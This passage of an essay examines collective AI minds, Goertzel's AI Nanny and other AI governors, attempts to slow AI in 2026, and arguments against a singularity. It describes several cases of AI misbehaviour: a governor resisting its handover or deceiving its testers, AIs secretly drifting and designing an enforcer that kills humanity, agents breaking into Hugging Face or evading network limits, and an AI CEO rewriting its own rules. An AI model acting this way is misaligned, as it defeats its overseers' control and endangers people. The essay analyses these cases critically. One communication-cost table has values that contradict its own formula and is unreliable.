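| Debate inside one reasoning model | No, the voices are parts of one process | Yes, if the model has a mind | One mind |
| City-like society of people and AIs | Yes, at least the people | No, its proponents reject a "meta-mind" | A society |
| Patchwork AGI | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | A network or organisation |
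| Automated corporation of AGIs | Probably, in the functional sense | Only if it has a shared theater as well as shared goals | Possibly a mindplex |

The corporation comes closest because it could have both strong members and strong central control. But if an AGI chief executive simply gave orders to everyone, the AGI's mind would be in charge and the corporation would have no separate mind.

Companies run by today's agents are much further away. At HurumoAI, journalist Evan Ratliff's experimental start-up, AI agents filled most posts, including co-chief executive and head of sales. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that when Ratliff joked about a company offsite, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours to plan one, and stopped only when he shut them down. The agents communicated plenty, but the company had no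 control system of its own for rejecting a pointless trip.

The agents also struggled to act as consistent individuals. One fired the human intern by voicemail and then messaged her as if she still worked there. Others invented facts, which stayed in their memories as true. HurumoAI therefore had unreliable members and depended on a human for much of its control.

An experiment in Amsterdam failed in a different way. Sander Klous, a professor of AI and audit, had AI agents run a business selling T-shirts and mugs with AI-generated art. According to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *AI een bedrijf laten runnen?* (2026), the rules allowed the AI chief executive to consult only the strategy director. The chief executive decided that legal questions belonged with the chief legal officer and rewrote the communication rules so it could consult that officer. The change may have been sensible, but it shows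 that the company's rules could not restrain the agents.

A single AI runs Andon Market, a San Francisco shop, and manages its three human employees. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop had lost $62,000 after four months and that one employee said she had to "boss the boss".

### The cost of communication

Large groups may spend so much effort communicating that they get little else done. A group of 10 has 45 pairs of members, while a group of 1,000 has 499,500. Suppose each member spends a fraction c of its time keeping up with each of the others. With n members, the group's useful output, measured in full-time workers, is:

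output = n × (1 − c(n − 1))

| Members | Output when c is 1% | Output when c is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25.5 | 47.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 90.1 |
| 500 | None | 250.5 |
| 1,000 | None | 1 |

If communication takes a tenth of the resources, the group can grow about ten times larger before output falls, but output still falls eventually. Agents can achieve reductions of this kind by exchanging internal states directly. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents can send only selected parts of their states and largely keep their performance.

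Ordinary organisations solve the problem by limiting who talks to whom. This is harder for a mindplex, whose members must interact tightly by definition. The shared theater may be its best solution, because members could all follow the same few important items instead of one another's every thought. The amount each member had to read would then stay roughly constant as the group grew. But something would still have to choose those items from a growing number of candidates, and if one member did this, it could come to dominate the rest.

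### One mind repeated

The easiest way to create a million AI agents is to copy one model a million times. Tomašev and colleagues point out that copies are less likely to have conflicting goals, which makes cooperation easier. But they may also make the same mistakes, so consulting more copies adds little.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in financial markets, uses a formula that makes this precise. If N agents have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is:

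(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the group grows, but the second does not. If ρ is 0.25, a million agents average out their errors no better than four independent ones would.

Using models from different companies prevents fewer shared errors than one might expect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Working together can also make agents more alike. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that one biased agent in a hiring task could pass its bias to the others, which kept it after the researchers removed the source. Mixing different models did not noticeably help.

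These results do not show that copies are a single mind. Identical twins share their genes but live separate lives, and two copies of a model can likewise have different memories, tools and tasks. If each controls its own actions, both could be members of a mindplex. The stronger objection is that such a mindplex might be little more intelligent than one of its members.

Goertzel's definition makes this problem harder to avoid. Copies can read one another's internal states easily because they represent ideas in the same way, but they also have the fewest new thoughts to share. Different models need some form of translation. Designers could give members separate experiences and let them confer only occasionally, as scientists do when they work on a problem independently before comparing results. The group would then be closer to an organisation than to a mindplex.

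## A single AI that governs the world

Goertzel's AI Nanny would put one AI in charge until people know how to make a singularity go well, unlike a mindplex, in which neither the whole nor its members would dominate. He chose the name because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. He wrote in 2011 that the idea irritates him because he hates bosses and wants the singularity at once. But he also finds government offensive and still thinks people need it.

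### What the AI Nanny would be

Goertzel gives the nanny four main features:

- general intelligence somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes
- connections to powerful surveillance systems all over the world, both online and physical
- control of a huge number of robots, with links to robot factories, self-driving cars and automated buildings
- a design with explicit goals, so that it takes the actions it calculates will best achieve them

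The AI governor's goals include strong inhibitions against changing those goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It must help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods. It must also prevent technologies that would threaten its other goals, and listen to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its goals. Within 200 years, a number Goertzel picked for convenience, it must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

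Goertzel calls his proposed AI nanny "mildly superhuman", but people could no more supervise it than an ape could supervise a person. Its intelligence is modest only compared with that of the machines Good and Yudkowsky expect.

Some of the goals also conflict. A more intelligent AI is a technology that could threaten the nanny's work, so the nanny has a reason to prevent the system that is supposed to replace it. It would have to let researchers learn how to build a superintelligence while stopping them from building one. After 200 comfortable years, a strong majority might also oppose the handover. Goertzel admits that his list is a simplified sketch, but a real design would have to rank these goals, and whether the nanny ever hands over power would depend on that ranking.

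Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, also considers a nanny that prevents the singularity forever. He presents both the delaying and the permanent versions as ways humanity could deliberately give up building superintelligence, one of Chalmers's defeaters.

### Testing the five premises

Goertzel's argument for building a nanny has five premises:

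1. Halting the exponential advance of technology is impracticable.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and prevent disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is much easier to build than a technology that would very probably launch a good singularity.
5. A permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable.

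The first four are empirical, and the fifth is normative, a judgement about what is good.

The first premise is probably true, since no government has seriously tried to halt technology in general. But the argument depends on the stronger claim that people cannot hold back even a few dangerous technologies while the rest advance. Kurzweil thinks people can do this, and calls it "fine-grained relinquishment". Goertzel replies that regulators are too slow and that enforcement gets harder as the means of destruction get cheaper, so his case against Kurzweil depends on the second and third premises.

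To illustrate the second, he imagined a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training joining forces with terrorists. Something similar had already happened in 1995, when Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that recruited trained scientists, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people. Such an alliance can form, but the cult's money and expertise did not produce destruction on the scale Goertzel feared. Whether AI changes this depends on how much of the missing skill it can supply.

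An incident in July 2026 supports the third premise. AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. An outside regulator would probably find such an attack harder to trace. However, training the most capable models still takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which are much easier to watch than a small laboratory.

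The fourth premise looks weaker than it did in 2011. Goertzel thought it would be fairly easy to turn an AGI into a nanny if its design already contained explicit goals, as in his own OpenCog project. He conceded that it could be harder with an AGI whose makers poorly understood its internal workings, such as a close copy of the human brain. He expected AGIs with explicit goals to come first. Today's leading systems are instead trained neural networks, whose internal workings their developers poorly understand and whose goals they cannot read or edit as a list.

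No event can test the fifth premise, and someone who expects any singularity to end in disaster would reject it. The argument also assumes that avoiding the dangers is worth two centuries under worldwide surveillance, a further value judgement, which Goertzel does not list. He defends it only by asking critics for a realistic but less odious alternative.

### Whether it would keep to its mandate

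Critics told Goertzel that nobody could specify the AI nanny's goals precisely. He agreed that this is a tough problem without a perfect solution, and pointed to the nanny's goal of staying open-minded about its own mistakes. But he admitted that the nanny could misinterpret that goal too. He replied only "Oops" to the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw only after the nanny takes over, and offered no remedy.

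Others worried that the nanny would become a dictator. Goertzel answered that "power corrupts" is a fact about human psychology, and that a machine designed to pursue certain goals has no reason to replace them with selfish ones. That is a good reply to the fear that power would change the nanny's character, but a poor one to AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources and protect itself. Goertzel described this argument as mainly evolutionary, and therefore not applicable to a nanny without rivals. But Omohundro's main point does not require rivals, since a nanny that sincerely wanted to end disease could conclude that it would cure more people by staying in power.

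The builders might also include a secret command that makes the nanny obey only them. Goertzel thought they would hesitate, because anyone who suspected this might torture them for the password. He preferred an open, international and democratic project. Openness would make a secret command harder to include, but it could also give everyone the knowledge to build an AGI without the nanny's restrictions.

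According to an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website about AI safety research, Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon raised the deeper objection that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a safe superintelligence. Goertzel disagrees because a superintelligence has to keep its goals while it repeatedly redesigns itself, whereas the nanny would hardly redesign itself.

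He is right that this removes one hard problem, but designers must still choose the right goals, get the machine to adopt them, and check that it has done so before it controls the world's robots. A nanny as far above us as we are above apes could also deceive its testers. "Most" therefore seems a fair estimate, and removing one problem probably doesn't reduce the difficulty enough to support Goertzel's claim that the nanny is much easier.

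### Other AI governors

A world under the nanny would be what Bostrom calls a singleton. In his 2006 essay *What is a Singleton?*, he wrote that the agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory. A democratic world government with few laws would qualify, so a singleton need not be a tyranny. A singleton could end arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off. But if it made a serious mistake, no outside power could correct or replace it.

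Bostrom gave a more careful argument for strong world government in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one could be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, someone would do it, so cities would be safe only if the authorities could stop almost every attempt. Bostrom concludes that surviving such an invention would require extremely effective policing, and that surviving other kinds of black ball would require effective global governance. He does not claim that the urn contains a black ball, or that the benefits of such policing outweigh its dangers.

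This supports Goertzel's second and third premises but does not show that the police must be an AI. Other writers have imagined governors with different tasks. The physicist Max Tegmark describes two in *Life 3.0* (2017), the gatekeeper and the protector god. Yudkowsky proposed an AI that acts on humanity's extrapolated wishes in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* includes a governor called Consensus-1.

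| Governor | Main task | When its rule ends |
|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | Protect people and delay the singularity | Within 200 years |
| Gatekeeper | Prevent any other superintelligence, and otherwise interfere as little as possible | Never |
| Protector god | Increase human happiness through interventions that people do not notice | Never |
| AI that follows extrapolated wishes | Do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer | Whenever those wishes require it |
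| Consensus-1 | Enforce a treaty between the United States and China | No fixed date |

The gatekeeper has the simplest task, so its designers would have less to specify, but it would block every benefit that only a superintelligence could provide. The protector god has to allow much preventable suffering, because people would notice the AI if it intervened more. Its secrecy lets people feel in charge but also keeps them from objecting to its rule.

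Yudkowsky's AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. He intended it as a starting point, not a permanent ruler, since people might on reflection want no ruler. The nanny must also consider what people would think if they knew more, but only about the action it is planning. Yudkowsky's AI extrapolates much further, so it could overrule what nearly everyone now wants. Goertzel considers Yudkowsky's proposal far more speculative than the nanny and thinks it would need astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science.

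*AI 2027* describes a different danger, that an AI enforcer may serve the AIs that designed it instead of humanity. The leading American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty and jointly design Consensus-1 to enforce it. The two governments cannot check the design themselves, so they have to trust the AIs. In one of the scenario's two endings, both AIs have secretly drifted from their makers' goals, and the enforcer they design eventually kills humanity.

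### How a governor could come to power

Governments could install an AI governor by agreement. Goertzel accepted that an AI nanny would need something like a world government, and in 2011 he thought the world was clearly moving towards greater unity, "albeit in fits and starts". He expected leaders to cooperate more once the risks became obvious. By late 2026 many leaders acknowledged the risks, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Donald Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Installing an AI governor would require governments to agree to far more than the regulation Trump opposed.

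Goertzel also thought it conceivable that one party could instead impose a governor without consulting anyone else. That party would need a large enough lead over every rival, and the rivals might attack before the system was ready. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) criticises Yudkowsky as elitist for suggesting that a small group might do best to develop advanced AI in secret. A governor that one group imposed on the world would be open to the same criticism, even if its builders meant well.

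The last possibility is gradual delegation, in which governments and companies hand AI one task after another because it does each better or more cheaply. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes this process. Nobody has to seize power or sign a treaty, so it is the easiest of the three to imagine starting from the present. But the resulting governor would have no written mandate and no date for handing power back. Delegation might also leave several AIs governing instead of one, unless the same AI ended up with most of the tasks or the AIs coordinated closely.

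Governments have begun to limit what they delegate to AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. If the rule held, it would prevent an AI from commanding armed force independently. It would be less effective against gradual delegation, because an official who approves whatever the machine recommends is still involved.

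### Vinge's argument that a ban must fail

All of these governors would have to stop people from building more dangerous machines. Vinge argued in 1993 that human governments could not do this. If the singularity can happen, he wrote, it will, even if every government is "in deadly fear of it". He reasoned that each advance in automation brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that banning it only ensures that someone else develops it first.

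He applied the same reasoning to rules built into a machine. Rules strict enough to be effective would make the machine less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition among humans would favour the more dangerous, unrestricted machine. This is a serious problem for the AI Nanny, which would have many such rules. It could succeed only if it came first and then prevented any unrestricted rival from emerging.

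A simple game shows what Vinge's argument against a ban assumes. Two countries each decide whether to pause or continue AI development. The numbers show how much the first country values each outcome, and the second country's values mirror them.

| First country's choice | The other pauses | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Continue | 4 | 1 |

The first country gets 1 more by continuing than by pausing, whatever the other does. The same is true for the other country, so both continue and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

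Inspection can change this result. If a country that continues has probability p of being caught, and then loses F as a penalty, pausing becomes the better choice once p × F is greater than 1. With a penalty of 2, inspectors would have to catch more than half of all violations.

The result also changes if winning is worth nothing. A government that expected a superintelligence to kill everyone, including its own citizens, would value continuing alone at far less than 3 and would pause as long as the other side did. Vinge therefore overstates his case when he says that even deadly fear would not stop the race. His argument works if governments fear their rivals more than the superintelligence, or if a single capable developer believes it can keep control.

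The history of weapons treaties suggests that bans work better when countries can detect violations. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere ended such tests by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, each of which could have detected the others' fallout. AI training is probably easier to detect than germ-weapons work but harder to detect than atmospheric nuclear tests. Inspectors could find large data centres, but better algorithms might let developers do the same work with fewer chips.

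### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

The most direct attempts came from AI companies. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause, which the Press Trust of India linked to an agent that had got past network restrictions during training. These decisions show that companies in a race will accept some delay when their own systems alarm them. But the pauses covered only some of the work, and OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model between its two pauses.

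In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, asked developers for a more lasting slowdown in AI progress so that work on its risks could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his reasons were that AI was starting to help build its successors and that more capable agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face attack could do much greater damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

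Under his three-step plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same continuing access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would next agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

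Amodei concedes much of Vinge's point with that condition, since he would slow down only if the main rival could not take advantage. The condition also gives the rival little reason to join. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Trump rejected it too, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei, but they could not commit either government to the plan.

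Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself. He accepts that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to go public. A limit on everyone's speed could also protect the leader's position. This is a reason for someone outside the industry to control the limit, but it does not show that a slowdown would be a mistake.

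*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation and an account of Anthropic's voluntary measures. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Zvi Mowshowitz) objects that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set a good example, which encourages other companies to race too. Vinge would have expected this, because a developer that fell far behind would lose its influence over the rest.

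The American government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page agreement in which the companies commit to monitor their models, maintain an internal team to check the controls, and submit to outside audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These measures could catch dangerous behaviour earlier, but they don't limit how capable a model may become or how quickly.

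The United States and China also agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, and the American one uses the name "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims of the talks as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and warning each other of serious incidents.

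The competition continued. Days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies could rent in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures and that the meeting produced no major breakthrough. Bessent maintained that the agreement on military AI would survive the rivalry. He may be right, because neither country has to give up its competitive position to keep a human involved in major operations.

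Nobody has tested Vinge's claim directly, since neither government has tried to ban superintelligence or even to limit the training of new models. Their reasons are largely the ones he gave. A limit that both could trust would require each to inspect the other's data centres, and the terms they announced in September don't include inspections.

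## The case that there will be no singularity

A singularity could fail to happen even if nobody tries to prevent it. Sceptics make three separate claims:

- No machine will surpass people at nearly everything.
- Machines may surpass people, but their improvement will not run away.
- Machines may become extremely capable, but society will change gradually and people will stay in control.

Each argument against a singularity could be true without the others. Steady progress could still produce a superhuman machine, and that machine could take decades to change how hospitals work. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, found ten speakers who saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Only two relied on the years it takes to build computing infrastructure. New AI systems can undermine the argument that there is no credible path faster than the argument about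 infrastructure.

### Vinge's account of failure

Vinge expected a singularity, but he also described the signs that one would not occur. In 1993 he wrote that hardware performance might begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. Computers would be very powerful, but none would ever "wake up".

Vinge (2005) returned to the idea in a talk at USENIX, a computing conference. In a scenario called "Legacy Software Forever", hardware levels off and programmers spend their time digging through old code. He suggested that software might obey a rule he called Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's law:

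E = c·log(H)

Here H is the power of the hardware, E is the most that software can achieve with it, and c is a constant. Each doubling of H adds the same fixed amount to E, so exponential progress in hardware yields only steady progress in software. Equal gains in E require ever larger increases in H, but a logarithm has no upper limit, so E can keep rising as long as H does.

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described the failure as a chain of events:

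1. Programmers cannot exploit better hardware, and their largest projects fail too badly for money to disguise.
2. Customers stop demanding faster chips, so manufacturers slow down. Moore's law fails although physics may allow further progress.
3. Materials research stagnates, partly because it depends on new generations of computers.
4. Strong AI never arrives, and few people are surprised.

He called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and joked that in 2040 nerds in old people's homes would be asking where the singularity was. He thought that humanity, if it survived, might have a long golden age with a smaller population and a high standard of living. But he considered repeated cycles of disaster and recovery much more plausible, and recommended self-sufficient settlements in space as insurance. He still regarded the singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

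Vinge's scenario cannot begin while customers keep buying better chips to run software that exploits them, as they have so far. EconoFact credits the boom in AI hardware and software with a significant share of US economic growth in 2025. Processor clock speeds did stop climbing quickly in the mid-2000s, roughly on Vinge's schedule, but the cause was heat, and manufacturers responded by putting more processors on each chip. The scenario therefore did not happen on its original dates, but it could still happen later if AI products disappoint buyers and investment in chips collapses.

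### Kelly's argument that intelligence is not a single scale

Vinge's scenario assumes that greater intelligence is possible and that people fail to build it. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, doubts that "smarter than humans" means anything. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argues as follows:

1. Intelligence consists of many abilities, and no single measure ranks them. A squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no human can do, but this does not place squirrels above us.
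2. Engineers have to make trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist.
3. A computer could imitate any mind given unlimited time and memory, but real computers have neither. Only something very like brain tissue can think in a very human way at human speed.
4. Every physical quantity we know of is finite, so intelligence probably is too, and its limit might be close to the human level.
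5. Intelligence alone does not solve problems. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and physicists a thousand times more intelligent than today's would still need a particle collider.

The best reply to the first step is that a machine can surpass people even if there is no single scale of intelligence. If it does better than we do at every task, we don't need to decide how much each task counts. Kelly in effect accepts this, because he also predicts that no single entity will outperform us at everything we do. He compares minds with machines in general, which together outdo people at every physical feat, although no single machine outdoes an average person at all of them.

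His argument therefore depends on trade-offs, which are severe when resources are fixed, but developers can add resources. A modern phone is a better camera than many of the cameras people owned thirty years ago, and also a better calculator and map. General language models have similarly replaced many specialised programs for translating and summarising text. They can also write software and solve research-level mathematics problems, so Kelly's forecast that no AI would be general-purpose now looks wrong. They run on silicon chips and converse at human speed, although their internal workings may be very unlike ours. His narrower forecast, that no single system will beat people at everything, still stands.

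Kelly's claim that no measure of AI's intelligence was doubling at regular intervals is also out of date. METR, for example, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the length of the tasks AI can complete had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. Kelly could answer that task length isn't intelligence, but he said he could find no evidence of such doubling however one measured intelligence.

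Kelly had asked Kurzweil this question, and Kurzweil replied that AI advances one level at a time and that each level takes exponentially more computing and complexity. Kelly took this as almost the opposite of an explosion. It is also close to Vinge's logarithmic rule. But Kurzweil thought AI was only a few levels from the human brain, in which case steady progress would be enough to reach it.

Kelly's fifth step has held up best. He calls the opposite belief "thinkism", and it is still impossible to discover a drug's long-term effects just by thinking about existing data. This limit is much weaker in mathematics and software, where a computer can often check an answer within minutes. Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery considerably. He admits he could be wrong, and he considers some kind of AI singularity highly unlikely but not impossible.

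### Thorstad's argument that growth will slow

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He argues against the claim that machine intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude above ours. One of Bostrom's models, for example, has intelligence doubling in 7.5 months, growing a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becoming infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, especially because rapid growth often stops. In 1960, three researchers fitted the world's population to a curve that reached infinity in 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, and forecasters expect it to level off.

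He expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs approved by the US regulator, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Replacing human researchers with AI would not solve this, because the remaining problems are themselves harder.

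Bottlenecks are another reason. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If p is 0.9, the result cannot exceed 10, however large s becomes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies computing power as a likely bottleneck in AI research, since better algorithms may need more of it for training and extra researchers may need more for experiments. Investment could also hit a limit if the economy does not grow fast enough to pay for it.

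Thorstad adds that performance has grown much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of a player's strength.

The Elo example is weak because the rating scale is logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points above should score a hundred. Linear growth in rating therefore means exponential growth in the odds. Whether progress looks explosive depends partly on the units used to measure it, which is a problem for both sides.

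A broader reply is that many people who expect an explosion already accept diminishing returns. Davidson and colleagues, for instance, allowed for them and still put the chance of accelerating software progress at about even. The outcome depends on whether AI adds research effort faster than the problems get harder. A bottleneck can also leave room for enormous change, since a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into a year. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly presents a mathematical model in which feedback too weak to cause a runaway still makes both AGI and superintelligence arrive sooner.

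If Thorstad is right, AI cannot keep accelerating over several orders of magnitude while each unit of research effort yields less. The results of 2025 and 2026 do not refute this, because he accepts that growth can accelerate for a while. They are less favorable to his view that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. People who work on AI may be unusually ready to believe in it, but the question is still disputed.

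### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may keep improving quickly, but argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that it will still take decades to transform society, as electricity did. They do not use "normal" to mean unimportant.

They divide the process into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build products with it, individuals learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a breakthrough in the first does little to remove the others. US air traffic control, for instance, still relies on technology from the mid-twentieth century despite the obvious drawbacks. In September 2025 their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. An AI cannot remove external obstacles, such as regulation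 and liability, by improving its own design.

They also think people will keep control of AI, and that more and more jobs will consist of controlling it. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, because human ability depends on tools as well as biology. Better AI gives people better tools, so the level of human ability that a machine has to exceed keeps rising.

The newsletter gives several predictions that events can check:

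- The world of 2027 will look much like the world of 2025.
- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections.
- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But giving to charity, though it costs money, does not necessarily go against what the donor wants, so the result does not quite refute the prediction.

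*Grounded Scaling* (2026) proposes another test. It predicts that AI agents will improve sharply once they work in environments that reliably check their actions, and treats smooth improvement as support for Narayanan and Kapoor. A sharp improvement would weaken their case less than the paper suggests, because their main claim is that society responds slowly to new capabilities.

### How fast people are adopting AI

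*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the usual evidence for fast adoption, that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this figure only measures how many people were curious, and that the next 100 million took about a year. Growth continued, however, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

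Their better point is that having access to a tool is different from using it for much of one's work. The table combines figures from the newsletter and Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, with figures from two August 2026 sources: the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*.

| Measure | Result |
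|---|---|
| US adults who used generative AI | About 40% |
| Share of US work hours in which people used it | 0.5% to 3.5% |
| ChatGPT users who chose a reasoning model on a given day, almost a year after release | Under 1% |
| Doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis | 11% in 2023, 12% in 2024 |
| US firms that use AI, on the same Census question | From 18% to 22% in eight months |
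| Firms with over $1 billion in revenue that are expanding their use of AI agents | From 27% to 40% in a year |
| Firms that report any effect on profits | 37%, unchanged in a year |

The large firms are adopting agents quickly, but the share of firms with a measurable benefit has not changed, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Adoption also varies greatly between sectors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that coding assistants became widespread among programmers within one to four years, but smaller businesses, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise and money to use AI. In *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025), eight interviewees described organisational inertia caused partly by the failure of earlier digital projects.

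Slow results so far do not prove that the eventual effect will be small. Electric power reached American factories in the 1880s, but most of the productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories around it. Productivity can dip while firms reorganise, then rise steeply, which economists call a J-curve. Today's figures fit the early part of such a curve as well as they fit lasting slow growth. The economist Krugman points to a less encouraging precedent, the productivity boom from information technology, which faded early.

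### Whether slow adoption rules out a singularity

AI might speed up its own adoption, which electricity could not do. A sufficiently capable system could learn how an organisation works and fit itself in, much as a new employee does. This reply is weaker where the obstacle is the law rather than a shortage of skill, because the system would still need permission to treat patients or fly aircraft.

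AI companies also do not have to wait for hospitals or airlines to adopt their products. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that the leading American laboratories would automate large parts of their own research and that their effective workforces would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands. If that happens, AI could advance a long way while most of the economy changes little. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* asks whether developers can build AGI in isolation from the wider economy. If AI has to learn from experience in ordinary workplaces, slow adoption will hold back its capabilities too.

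AI can do damage before any customer adopts it, contrary to the claim that risks arise only when people deploy it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were taking part in a test. Politics, however, can slow AI at any stage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites the Trump administration's reaction to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, as a reason to take political barriers more seriously.

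In June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor still described AI in their newsletter as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

Critics also object to the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology* argues that a gradual start does not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that when machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to work that used their brains, but it is unclear what they would turn to if machines replaced brain power too. In an interview with Persuasion (2026), Narayanan faced the similar objection that something on the scale of electricity seems abnormal even if it takes decades. He answered that AI is a technology to take seriously.

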